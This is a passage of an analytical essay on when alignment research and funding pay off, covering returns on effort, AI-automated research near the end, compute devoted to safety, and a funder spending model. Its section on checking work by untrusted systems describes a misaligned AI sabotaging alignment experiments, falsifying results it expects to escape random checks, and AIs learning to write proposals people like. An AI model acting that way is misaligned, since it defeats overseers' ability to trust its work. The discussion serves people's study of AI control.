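The returns exponent η roughly accounts for crowding and unproductive newcomers. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, set it at 0.3 for research spending. This was Cook's quick personal guess, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling the effort raises progress by only 23%.

In the running example, the first 15 years still yield 15 units of progress. Each of the last three years yields 45^0.3, or about 3.1 units, for about 9.4 units over the three years. The first 15 years therefore produce about 61% of the progress with 10% of the effort.

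This treats early and late progress as equally useful, which Ord and Tyre would dispute. Suppose one unit of late progress is worth k units of early progress because late researchers can see what they are dealing with. The late total is then 9.4k, and the two periods contribute equally when k is about 1.6. At k = 10, roughly Ord's factor of ten, the late share is about 86%.

| Returns exponent η | Late progress before weighting | Early share at k = 1 | k at which the periods balance | Late share at k = 10 |
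|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 77% | 3.4 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 61% | 1.6 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 29.4 | 34% | 0.5 | 95% |
| 1 | 135 | 10% | 0.1 | 99% |

Every row of the table has the same effort curve, with 90% of the effort in the last three years, but the early share of progress ranges from 1% to 77%. Whether the early years matter therefore depends on η and k, not on the share of effort.

The same formula gives the amount of late effort needed to replace early work. If η is 0.3 and the field does nothing for 15 years, then at k = 1 it would need about 1,080 units of effort a year in the final stretch to reach the same total progress, 24 times the 45 units in the example. At k = 10 it would need only about 74. The progress lost to Byrnes's hibernation also depends on k. If the trigger and the end point both came five years sooner, the field would lose 5 of its 150 units of effort, which would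 reduce its progress by 20% at k = 1 but by under 5% at k = 10.

Crowding also raises the relative value of an extra early hour more than it did with the exponent of 0.5 used earlier. At η = 0.3 and k = 10, an extra early hour is worth about 1.4 times as much as a late one, although the late years supply 86% of all progress.

Using a single pair of values also ignores the distinction that matters most to Soares, between conceptual research and studying the behaviour of a nearly dangerous system. Studying such a system probably has a high η, because many people can do it at once, and a high k, because the system has to exist first. Both values are probably low for conceptual research. At η = 0.6 and k = 10, 95% of progress comes late, while at η = 0.1 and k = 1, 77% comes early. If a solution needs both kinds of research, adding them together is misleading, because a surplus of one can't make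 up for a lack of the other.

### How long the serial steps are

Ord was least certain about serial depth of all the considerations in his essay, and he didn't know how early sequential research would need to start. The business examples he had seen spanned a couple of years at most. Steps of that length would fit into the last three years of the running example, with little room for a false start.

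Business projects may be a poor guide to conceptual research, because a company that builds a skyscraper or a large program can usually list most of the steps before it begins. Soares compares alignment to general relativity, which took Einstein about eight years, and to Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. Those are famous cases of unusually deep work, and alignment may need less. Neither Soares nor Ord offers a systematic sample of research problems.

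Better tools might also shorten the steps. Participants in *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggested taking over researchers' cooking and lawn-mowing, paying for advanced mathematics tutors who are always on call, and fine-tuning AI models to assist with research. One reader of Soares restated his argument as three stages that each take at least five years. That reader expected support staff and AI tools to keep shortening a stage after adding researchers no longer helped, but only down to some minimum. Three five-year stages fit into the running example if the field starts them by the end of year 3. They would fit into the final stretch only if tools cut each one to a year.

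Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a related limit on R&D in general. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he criticises growth models in which enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast, as the formula effort^η also allows. He gives the example of a robot factory trying to produce each robot more quickly or cheaply. However many engineers join the team, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. On this view, the 1,080 units a year calculated above might achieve no more than a much smaller number would.

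The ceiling rises as tools improve. An accurate simulator would let the engineers test many changes at once, and faster chips would shorten experiments whose computations must run in order. Trammell thinks tools have historically improved quickly enough that a lack of researchers usually limited progress more than the ceiling did. This partly supports the view that late effort will be productive. But he thinks the ceiling matters most when research inputs grow extremely quickly, as they would in a 45-fold jump.

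Automated researchers could add labor without years of training, but they may not speed up the conceptual steps much. The results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) cover problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not carry over to open-ended research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), Africa thinks AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, but people still have to turn vague concerns into precise questions and judge which directions matter. He did not expect that to change within 18 months.

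Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling rises. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. This experiment would be much harder to run on the conceptual work Soares and Byrnes have in mind, because researchers don't agree on how to measure progress in it.

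## The view that AI systems will do most of the research near the end

A late surge in research would be less limited by the need to train and manage newcomers if AI did the work. Once one system can do useful alignment research, a developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. The surge could also start without an accident or a scandal, because the arrival of capable enough AI would trigger it.

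The rate of alignment research near the end would then depend on how much research labour the available computing power can supply and what share of it goes to alignment. If 1 unit in the running example is a year's work by 1,000 people (about the size of the field when the Alignment Forum argument appeared), going from 1 unit a year to 45 takes AI labour equivalent to another 44,000 researchers. A developer with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers would have to give 44% of it to alignment, while one with the equivalent of a million would have to give 4.4%.

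### Cotra on crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described this kind of surge in an interview released in February 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. She had led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. Cotra said crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research at a leading AI company. Progress that people had expected to take 10, 20 or 30 years might then take a year or two, or even six months.

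AI systems might not be very dangerous at the start of this period, but they could become so within months. Cotra wants developers to use those months to move as much AI labour as possible from improving AI to protecting people against later generations of it. The first systems would help people control and align their successors, which would help with the generation after that. AI systems would also patch software vulnerabilities, prepare for engineered diseases and help governments reach compromises. She says the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in making later AI safe.

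Cotra thinks the plan works only if the interval for carrying it out lasts at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown, and if people notice it coming. If an AI went from ordinary competence to extreme superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

AIs could also become good at speeding up AI research before they can help with safety. Cotra imagines AIs that are brilliant at making their successors learn more efficiently but useless for everything else, including safety research. A company's research could then accelerate for six months while it had no AI that could help with the danger. She thinks this is less of a problem for alignment than for policy or moral philosophy, because much alignment work resembles the machine-learning research that companies are trying hardest to automate. Her friends in technical safety already got large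 speed-ups from AI, while she got much less help with making grants and thinking about strategy. During crunch time, developers could also use AIs that are good at AI research to train other AIs in the missing skills.

Cotra plans around the prediction that AIs will do this work, but she does not recommend waiting for them. She suggests that people specialise now in what AIs will find hardest to do when that time comes. Her example is stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time however clever the planners are. In alignment, the long chains of conceptual work that Soares describes would be a natural candidate.

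### How much faster research might go

In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, estimated the size of an automated workforce and its effect on progress. He thought the computing power he expected a leading company to have around 2029 or 2030 could supply the equivalent of 100 million human workers. He divided this by ten because the AIs might need extra computation on each task to reach human level, and by ten again to reach the quality of the very best researchers, which left one million.

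He then converted the million into a smaller number of faster AI researchers. He guessed that each would work five times as fast as a person and gain another factor of three by never stopping. Handing easy subtasks to faster, weaker models might double the speed, and better coordination might double it again. Multiplying these gives 60, which he rounded down to 50, leaving 20,000 AI researchers working at 50 times human speed. He expected OpenAI to have 2,000 to 5,000 human researchers at that point, equivalent to perhaps 200 to 400 of the very best.

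Progress would not rise in proportion, because all these researchers would need computers for their experiments. Greenblatt's model accounts for this and for the inefficiency of working in parallel, and it estimates that progress would be about 50 times as fast as it is now. He thought that was too extreme, so he lowered his median to about 20 times, or a bit less, for the moment when automation is complete. He called the whole exercise wild speculation. At his 25th percentile, progress is barely faster than before, and somewhere around the 75th or 80th it is "completely insane".

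He did not expect the 20-fold rate to last, because the AIs would use up the easier discoveries. He expected the first year to bring about five years' worth of ordinary AI progress, perhaps four, with much of it in the first six months. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him about this estimate in *Ryan Greenblatt*, in the summer of 2026, his median was still four or five years of progress in one year. But he now expected full automation around 2030 or 2031, about two years earlier than he had in 2025.

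Better data might narrow the range. Greenblatt suggested looking for cases at Google where a team received more or less computing power than intended, and seeing how its output changed. A company could also deliberately give some researchers far less computing power than others as an experiment. He estimated that people had spent only about eight person-years modelling this kind of acceleration.

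All of these figures are for AI research and development as a whole, and alignment might speed up less. Greenblatt told Patel that AI research suits automation because much of it is easy to check. For example, companies can measure whether a change to a training recipe reaches the target sooner, and they can train AIs on thousands of small tasks of that kind. He expects the skill to carry over fairly well to work that is harder to check, but least well to decisions about large experiments that a company can try only a few times. Patel was more doubtful. He said AIs had proved impressive specific results in mathematics but had not produced impressive new theories, and he thought it would be harder to train them to find new ways of thinking about a problem. Greenblatt replied that AIs could already produce small pieces of theory and were steadily getting better at it.

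If part of alignment research still needs people, that part soon takes up most of the time. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 of them twentyfold but doesn't speed up the other 20. The project then takes 24 days, about a quarter as long. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days.

Greenblatt has also made a rough estimate, which he described as quite optimistic, for safety and security work. Developers might have one year with AIs that triple the pace of research and another with AIs that multiply it by ten, but lose half the benefit to safety precautions, delays in adopting the tools and the difficulty of speeding up this kind of work. He put the gain at about 6 extra years of progress. If an ordinary year in the running example produces 1 unit of progress, the last three years would then supply 9 of 24 units, or 38%, which is substantial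 but far below 90%.

Automation would also bring the end point closer. If AI progress runs four and a half times as fast, the three-year final stretch shrinks to eight months. To do 135 units of alignment work in that time, the field would need to do about 200 units a year instead of 45. How far alignment gets by the end point therefore depends on how much AI speeds it up compared with everything else a developer is doing. If AI sped up both 20-fold, alignment would be no further ahead at the end point than it would have been without automation.

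### Human understanding and AI labour

If AI will do most of the work, human research done now may seem negligible. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, questioned this inference in a short LessWrong post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). He argued that it relies on the assumption that human and AI research simply add up, so that alignment is solved once the total reaches the required amount. He thought advocates of a pause in AI development often make a similar assumption, because they want to gain time for research that they implicitly expect to go faster later.

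In his multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers. They choose directions and judge results, and the more they understand, the better they can use each AI. The expertise people build now might yield ten times as much research output at crunch time.

Suppose human understanding is 10 and AI labour is 90, in arbitrary units. In the additive model, the output is 100, and 10% more understanding raises it to 101, a gain of 1%. In the multiplicative model, the output is 10 times 90, or 900, and 10% more understanding raises it to 990, a gain of 10%. Only the percentages can be compared, because the two outputs are in different units.

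The effect of the nearsightedness Ord describes also depends on the model. Suppose early understanding turns out to be only a tenth as useful as people thought. In the sum, it now contributes 1 alongside the other term's 90, so 10% more of it raises the total by about 0.1%. In the product, output falls from 900 to 90, but 10% more understanding still raises it by 10%. Someone who believes the multiplicative model can therefore heavily discount early work and still think more of it is worth doing.

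The contrast is similar in the running example if the 15 early units build understanding and AI supplies the 135 late ones. Doubling the early work adds 10% to the sum but doubles the product. The real relationship could lie between the two. For instance, if output is proportional to understanding raised to the power 0.3, 10% more understanding adds about 3% to output. Gietelink Oldenziel called both models highly simplified and did not estimate which fits better.

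A commenter on the post asked what someone should do in 2025 if they wanted AIs to solve a particular problem early in crunch time. They could work on the problem themselves, so that they could later supervise AIs as a professor supervises graduate students. Or they could work on scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AIs whose work people can't fully check. The commenter's examples were monitoring an AI's written reasoning and internal activity, procedures for containing untrusted models, mathematical verification, and debates between AIs. The commenter preferred oversight, expecting that a shortage of expert supervisors would not delay research for long. In the commenter's view, the larger obstacle would be that developers couldn't safely use their most capable models, and better oversight would help with everyone's problems at once.

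That reply implies that the product is limited by how much of the AI labour developers are willing to use. Suppose 90 units of AI labour exist but a cautious developer will use only 30. With understanding at 10, the output is 300. Increasing understanding by 10% would raise the output to 330, while oversight good enough to make 60 units usable would raise it to 600.

Another participant doubted that progress on oversight could be measured. The reply had included the phrase "for the same chance of catastrophe" when discussing the deployment of stronger models, but experts' estimates of the chance of doom run from 0.0001% to 99%, and this participant saw no scientific way to settle the disagreement without fundamental research. The defender of oversight answered that the relevant chance is that of a particular model, used in a particular way, causing a particular disaster, and that experts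 should disagree much less about this, especially after extensive testing. When the critic said that nobody could quantify those chances either, the defender suggested a weaker standard, which was that a company's safety team should be equally worried by both plans. The plans can be compared by this standard, but a team may become less worried even when the danger hasn't fallen.

The thread also contains a proposal for how to use the time before crunch time, which divides the work into three kinds:

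- problems that people must solve before they can speed up research safely and usefully with AI, such as scalable oversight
- problems that AI will find hard to speed up, such as very conceptual research and policy
- problems that a few years of effort could turn from hard to easy for AI to speed up, with the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as the example

The last kind of work would make a late surge more productive even if it produced no solution itself. If researchers can turn a vague question into one with a checkable answer by year 15, they can hand it to any number of AIs in year 16. The proposal gives no way to recognise such questions in advance, and a team could spend years on one that stays hard.

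Someone asked whether the post meant that current research is mainly a way of training researchers. Gietelink Oldenziel hadn't intended that, but thought the training and the results both mattered. The questioner had found language models helpful mainly on subjects they almost understood already, because the models often gave several convincing wrong answers before the right one. They said the models multiply competence, but warned that some people's competence is negative. If so, more AI labour would make those people's research worse.

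### What automated researchers did in 2026

In an August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set automated researchers to work on ten alignment failures. They also compared them with 28 human researchers, but advise caution about that comparison. The results are evidence that AI can take over the search for remedies once people have identified a failure and found a way to measure it, but much weaker evidence that AI can find failures no one has described.

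*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested AI agents on less clearly defined work. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the study concerns AI research in general, not alignment specifically. It does suggest that engineering was no longer the main obstacle, and that people who knew the subject could still see faults in the work. AI agents would probably have had the same difficulty in mid-2026 with alignment research that depends on similar judgement.

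Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that its own models made the ratings behind this figure. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours needed someone to intervene.

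These measures suggest that automation is moving quickly inside the companies best placed to use it. But both cover AI research as a whole, so a rise in either could come entirely from work on making models more capable. They also measure how much AI is doing, not how much faster research goes. Cotra mentioned a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, in which software developers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use AI. That trial used much older models and she didn't expect the result to last, but it is a reason to measure output directly. She would also like companies to report what fraction of their code changes AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews, since progress can't become extremely fast while people have to approve everything.

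### How much of the labour would go to safety

Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that companies don't follow it. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of them to safety. Even if the company had fully automated its research, this would raise alignment effort in the running example only from 1 unit a year to 1.1. The last three years would then hold 18% of all alignment effort, compared with 17% if the AIs did no alignment work.

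The same share of Greenblatt's workforce of one million would be 1,000 researchers. That would double the size of the field, but most of its work would still happen in the early years.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. The team's first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, so the promise was an early attempt at the plan Cotra describes. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused its requests.

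The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of its original stock would be only 1.25% of what it had four years later. For such a commitment to remain substantial in crunch time, a company would have to promise a share of the computing power it has then and define what counts as alignment research.

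One broken promise doesn't show that every company would do the same, and OpenAI's internal decisions aren't fully public. Still, OpenAI made the promise voluntarily, and the pressure to use the same computers for other things would be much greater during crunch time. Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, wrote in his February 2026 summary that none of the companies had said what fraction of their AI labour they would redirect.

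Competition explains much of the difficulty, since a company that moves half its AI researchers to safety may fall behind one that doesn't. Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview that companies could all agree to spend, say, 50% of their computing power on safety, so that none would lose its position. Cotra thought such a contract would run into antitrust law. A legal requirement would avoid that problem, but regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing, which takes more technical expertise than she thinks they have.

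She also doubts that a large corporation can change direction abruptly. She thinks it would be more likely to succeed if it increased safety's share of its effort each year as its AIs improved. She would like companies to report how much of their human labour, AI labour and fine-tuning effort goes to safety, so that outsiders could see before crunch time whether the share was rising.

Safety research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on the share of AI workers assigned to it. Greenblatt guessed that an automated company might use a fifth of its computing power to run AI workers, three-fifths for their experiments and a fifth for training large models. A safety team with many AI researchers but little computing power for experiments could do theory and planning, but would struggle with the kind of empirical work that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues automated.

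Groups outside the companies could do some of the research if they could buy AI labour. Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries, and that within a few years most of it might go to running AI models. This might not happen if a company far ahead of its rivals kept its best models to itself, or if the price of computing power rose beyond what a charity can pay. Cotra expected the leading companies to be close together at the start of crunch time, and therefore willing to sell, but was much less sure about what would happen later. Greenblatt thought outside customers could lose almost all access, because developers would find their own research a more valuable use of their computers.

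### Checking work by systems nobody fully trusts

Having AI systems do a large share of the research helps only if people can use what they produce. Cotra describes a dilemma for developers who don't yet know whether their AIs are aligned: checking everything slows the research down, but if they stop checking, they may give a misaligned system the power to take over.

The need for human review could limit how much AI research is usable. Suppose that reviewing a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it. Reviewing the work of the 44,000 AI researchers needed in the running example would take 4,400 people, more than four times the size of the human field. If all 1,000 people in the field did nothing but review, they could handle 10 units of AI work a year. The last three years would contain 30 usable units, or 67% of the total, and the other AI output would go unused or unchecked.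 AIs could raise this limit by reviewing one another's work, but people would then need grounds for trusting the AI reviewers.

AIs can produce wrong research without intending to. Cotra expects them to do best on tasks where success is quick and easy to recognize, such as writing a program that runs. Rewarding an AI for research proposals that people like trains it to write proposals that people like, which may be wrong. Alignment research is especially prone to this problem when its value will become clear only once a more powerful system exists.

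A misaligned AI might also sabotage the work. Greenblatt described AIs that corrupt alignment experiments while doing excellent work on medicine and industry, so that people conclude the danger has passed. Random checks offer limited protection. If people thoroughly check one result in ten and an AI needs to falsify only one, it has a 90% chance of escaping notice. More capable AIs could improve those odds by falsifying results that people are unlikely to examine closely.

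Wiblin suggested that alignment might be the worst task to give an AI that people don't trust. Cotra disagreed. In her view, moving untrusted AIs from alignment to other protective work would not remove the problem. A misaligned AI that might want to threaten people with a biological weapon would have just as much reason to do poor work on biodefence as on alignment. It might also undermine efforts to improve human reasoning, since people who reason better are more likely to notice that it is misaligned.

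She was still fairly optimistic that developers could get useful work from early systems, before they become superintelligent, by combining control techniques with alignment methods and tools for examining a model's internal workings. Others see little to support such confidence yet. Tom Reed, introducing a June 2026 interview with a researcher at Resolution, a new nonprofit, wrote that the leading companies all have broadly similar plans. The researcher thought the plans could work but nobody had a strong argument that they would.

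Greenblatt thinks developers could probably control AI researchers that are about as capable as humans, especially if they slowed down somewhat, and perhaps slightly more capable ones. He doubts they could control AIs that are far beyond human level and all share the same hidden aims. If he is right, the most trustworthy AI labour would come early in crunch time, and a company would have to move it to safety research before seeing how fast its rivals would advance.

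## A model of when funders should spend

A funder who expects a surge of alignment research shortly before an AI catastrophe or a pivotal act must decide how much to spend now and how much to save for the surge. Cook and Corlouer made the fullest attempt to calculate the answer. Their October 2022 model has a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers) has set aside for AI risk. The funder chooses a spending schedule to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They estimated that the movement was spending at most 3% of this money a year, and tentatively concluded that it should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

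### The equations

The funder's capital, M, grows through investment returns and new donations at a rate r. It shrinks with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I. With M′ for the change in M per year,

M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I

Research, R, is a stock of technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence, I, is the degree of control that safety-minded people have over how AGI is developed, through anything from personal connections to legislation. Spending adds to both stocks with diminishing returns, and both lose value over time:

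R′ = x_R^η_R · R^α_R + λ_R·R

I′ = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c + λ_I·I

Each η is a returns exponent. A positive α means that what the field already has makes further progress cheaper, and a negative α means it makes progress dearer. Each λ is negative, so the last term is the yearly loss. The factor c falls over time, because companies and governments will compete for influence over AI developers. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ_I, but with the negative value Cook and Corlouer use, influence would then grow by itself.)

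The two stocks together give "preparedness", S:

S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the two stocks add up. As ρ falls, the scarcer stock increasingly limits the total. Cook chose 0.3 because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing developers.

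The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given level of preparedness follows an S-shaped curve:

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

At S₀ the chance is 50%, and l sets how steep the curve is. Extra preparedness helps most in the middle and very little at either end. (One published version omits the reciprocal, which would give probabilities above 1.)

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive. The objective therefore multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability, p(t), that AGI arrives then. It also discounts later dates at a rate d, because some other catastrophe might make the work useless first:

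U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·e^(−dt) dt

Saving lets a funder spend more later because the money grows, but the savings don't help at any date before the funder spends them. No formula gives the best spending schedule directly, so Cook and Corlouer search for it numerically. They warn that the search doesn't always find it.

### The best curve when the date is known

The problem is much simpler if the funder knows the end point and spends only on research. Suppose research loses a fraction δ of its value each year and its price doesn't depend on the existing stock. A dollar that the funder spends a year later has earned interest, and the research it buys has had less time to decay. But piling more dollars into the later year brings diminishing returns. These effects balance when spending grows at the rate

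g = (r + δ)/(1 − η)

With capital growing at 8.5% a year, a 3% yearly loss and η at 0.3, spending should grow by about 16% a year. In the running example, which covers 18 years, 41% of spending would then fall in the last three. If the value of research also rose steadily, so that work at the end was worth ten times as much as work at the start (roughly Ord's factor), the share would be about 65%. Without that rise, η would have to be about 0.85, well above Cook's 90% interval, for the share to reach 90%.

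A funder could still produce the running example's curve by saving, without any accident or scandal. If its capital grows 8.5% a year and the first year's 1 unit is 2.4% of that capital, it can afford 1 unit a year for 15 years and 45 a year for the last three. The movement's actual spending rate was in this range. But with η at 0.3, the best schedule would also start at about 2.5% of capital a year and would produce about 18% more research for the same money.

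A low spending rate is defensible if AGI is 18 years away and the funder knows it. If AGI is 8 years away, the same calculation gives a first-year rate of about 9%. Uncertainty about the date also favours spending earlier, since a funder who saves for year 16 may face AGI in year 8.

### Guesses from 2022

The full model has around 40 inputs. Cook supplied the values and said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The main inputs were as follows.

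| Input | Cook's guess | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Returns exponent for research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns exponent for influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Yearly rate of loss, research | 3% | 1% to 20% |
| Yearly rate of loss, influence | 25% | 15% to 300% |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1 billion to $15 billion |
| Initial growth of capital | 20% | 5% to 40% |
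| Eventual growth of capital | 8.5% | 3% to 15% |

The 2% discount rate makes success in 2100 worth 21% as much as success in 2022. To estimate how quickly research loses value, Cook asked how much of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. He guessed between 1% and 30%, which implies a loss of roughly 4% to 16% a year. He uses a lower rate of 3%, which is reasonable if some of the research stock is on topics other than those models.

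The starting capital was out of date within weeks, because Cook's $32.3 billion estimate of the whole movement's wealth included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. In the model, halving the starting capital lowers the best achievable utility by 31%, and multiplying it by ten roughly doubles it. A richer funder should also spend a larger fraction each year, because it can reach the steep part of the success curve directly, while a poorer one does better to save until it can.

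AGI forecasts have also shortened. Cook cited a median of 2040 from Metaculus, a forecasting site. By July 2026, the site's median for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away, which is sooner than the eight years in the model's shortest case.

### How the best rate varies

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median arrival dates and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the best average spending rate from 2022 to 2030 as a share of capital. The figure in brackets is the gain in utility over spending 4% every year, half on research and half on influence.

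| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (38%) | 18% (18%) | 15% (12%) |
| Medium | 30% (39%) | 12% (15%) | 10% (12%) |
| Hard | 35% (12%) | 6% or 8% (6%) | 5%, 6.5% or 9% (2%) |

Two cells contain more than one spending rate because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different places. For a hard problem, spending should be slower when AGI is further off if the rates are 8% for 2040 and 5% for 2050, but faster if they are 6% and 9%. In their discussion, Cook and Corlouer also put the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in their table.

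"Difficulty" combines the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 with the steepness of the curve. That chance is 25% in the easy case and 4% in the hard one. By the formula for Q, the field needs about 5.5 more units of preparedness to reach a 50% chance in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard one. The best rate for a hard problem probably drops so sharply when the median moves from 2030 to 2040 because the funder starts far from the steep part of the curve, and ten more years of investment returns may let it get there.

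The gains are relative, so they can look larger than they are. A 12% improvement on a 4% chance of success adds about half a percentage point. For a hard problem and a 2050 median, the best schedule is almost no better than the flat 4% schedule.

Cook and Corlouer also varied how existing research affects the price of new research. The best early spending rate rose whether existing research made new research cheaper (α_R of 0.5) or more expensive (−0.5). They called the second case "highly serial" and left its surprising result for later work. That case doesn't capture the serial depth that worries Soares, because a funder in this model never has to wait for one step to finish before paying for the next.

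Cook and Corlouer tested whether a funder who expects AGI soon should still save in case it comes late, and found that the funder usually shouldn't. The exception they give requires a very low current chance of success, a steep part of the curve that the funder could reach in a few decades, and a low discount rate. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more favourable case for the late scenarios. Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but points out that longer ones give people's resources and understanding time to grow before the critical period. Cook and Corlouer's equations include the growth of money but not better judgement about how to spend it.

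In November 2022 Cook looked for spending schedules that do well across the uncertainty in nearly all the inputs. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before and 6% after. He used few random samples and called the results preliminary. These rates are still above 3%, but by much less than the headline range of 5% to 35% suggests. The low end of the fixed-rate range equals the 4% that he and Corlouer had used as a naive baseline.

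### Building capacity and using it up

Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to Ord's distinction between building up resources and doing direct work. The funder has a stock of capacity that grows over time, including skills, people and trust. It can use up some of this capacity on work that helps immediately but soon loses its value, such as putting safety measures into current systems or asking AI developers for favours. Cook and Corlouer call this "crunching". Capacity grows at 40% a year at first and eventually at 20%, while the direct work decays at 50% a year.

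In this model, the best spending curve rises towards the end. At first, the funder should use at most about 3% of its capacity a year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. Crunching reaches its maximum only after the most likely year for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is worthwhile as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls.

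One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. It does follow from the inputs, because when a resource grows by 20% a year or more, using some of it early leaves much less for later. But that growth rate is the most doubtful input. As Ord's remarks on recruitment suggest, a field can't keep growing that fast for decades.

### The fire alarm as a quantity

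In the first model, the funder learns from a fire alarm exactly how many months remain until AGI. It then spends part of its remaining money at a constant rate until AGI arrives. Cook guessed that the alarm would come six months before AGI, based on how far a less cautious developer might be behind one that had built AGI but was holding it back. He assumed the funder could spend only about 10% of its remaining money, since it might doubt the alarm or be unable to sell assets and make payments quickly enough.

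He expected that money to buy very little research. Useful work might be possible only in secure facilities, panic would make coordination worse, and people who believe AGI is near may care less about pay. He therefore lowered the returns exponent for research from 0.3 to 0.05 during the alarm. At 0.05, a 45-fold increase in spending buys only 1.2 times as much research, compared with 3.1 times at the ordinary exponent. He also thought returns could be better because people would know what AGI looked like, could carry out plans they had prepared, and might be more open to safety concerns.

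The alarm still raised utility by 36% when the funder spent 10% of the money over six months, and by 56% when it spent 20% over a year. A utility of 0.30 would become 0.41 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. Some of the gain may come from extra time. When a user adds an alarm, p(t) has to give the date of the alarm, and AGI follows six months or a year later. If the user leaves the dates unchanged, the funder therefore gets six or twelve more months to work.

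In these runs, the best schedule had a funder who could count on an alarm spend more before it, even though an alarm might seem like a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer hadn't expected this. They speculated that an alarm has a similar effect to more starting money, which also raises the best spending rate.

The success curve shows how this could happen. Its slope is l·Q·(1 − Q), where Q is the chance of success, so the slope is 0.09·l at 10% and 0.16·l at 20%. If last-minute work raises the chance from 10% to 20%, an extra unit of preparedness adds nearly 1.8 times as much to it, even if the funder bought that unit years earlier. Early research also makes work during the alarm more productive. Cook assumed that doubling the stock beforehand would increase research during the alarm by 23%.

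Neither effect guarantees the result. An alarm also makes savings more useful, which favours spending less beforehand. And if the chance of success is already above 50%, last-minute work moves the funder onto a flatter part of the curve, where early work adds less. Cook's later simulations allowed for spending after an alarm. He expected that removing this option would probably raise the best early spending rate, the opposite of what the earlier runs showed.

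### What the model leaves out

Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model was that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, such as work in universities. A user can represent this research only crudely, by letting the research stock grow by itself or by raising the discount rate to allow for someone else solving the problem. They reasoned that the omission does no harm if there is little outside research, and that the funder's spending schedule hardly matters if there is a lot.

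The 90% claim depends on outside research of this kind, because a trigger is supposed to bring it in. Suppose outsiders supply the 44 extra units a year in the running example. With η at 0.3, one more unit in a 45-unit year adds about a fourteenth as much progress as it would in a 1-unit year. A funder that expects a surge from outside therefore has a reason to spend its own money before the surge arrives, unless it could use late money to direct what the newcomers do.

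In the model, AGI's arrival date also doesn't depend on what the funder does. The funder's influence can make a good outcome more likely but can't delay AGI, and its spending can't speed AGI up by drawing attention to it. Cook and Corlouer doubted that funders could delay AGI by enough to change the results, especially if AGI was close, though they were less sure about longer timelines.

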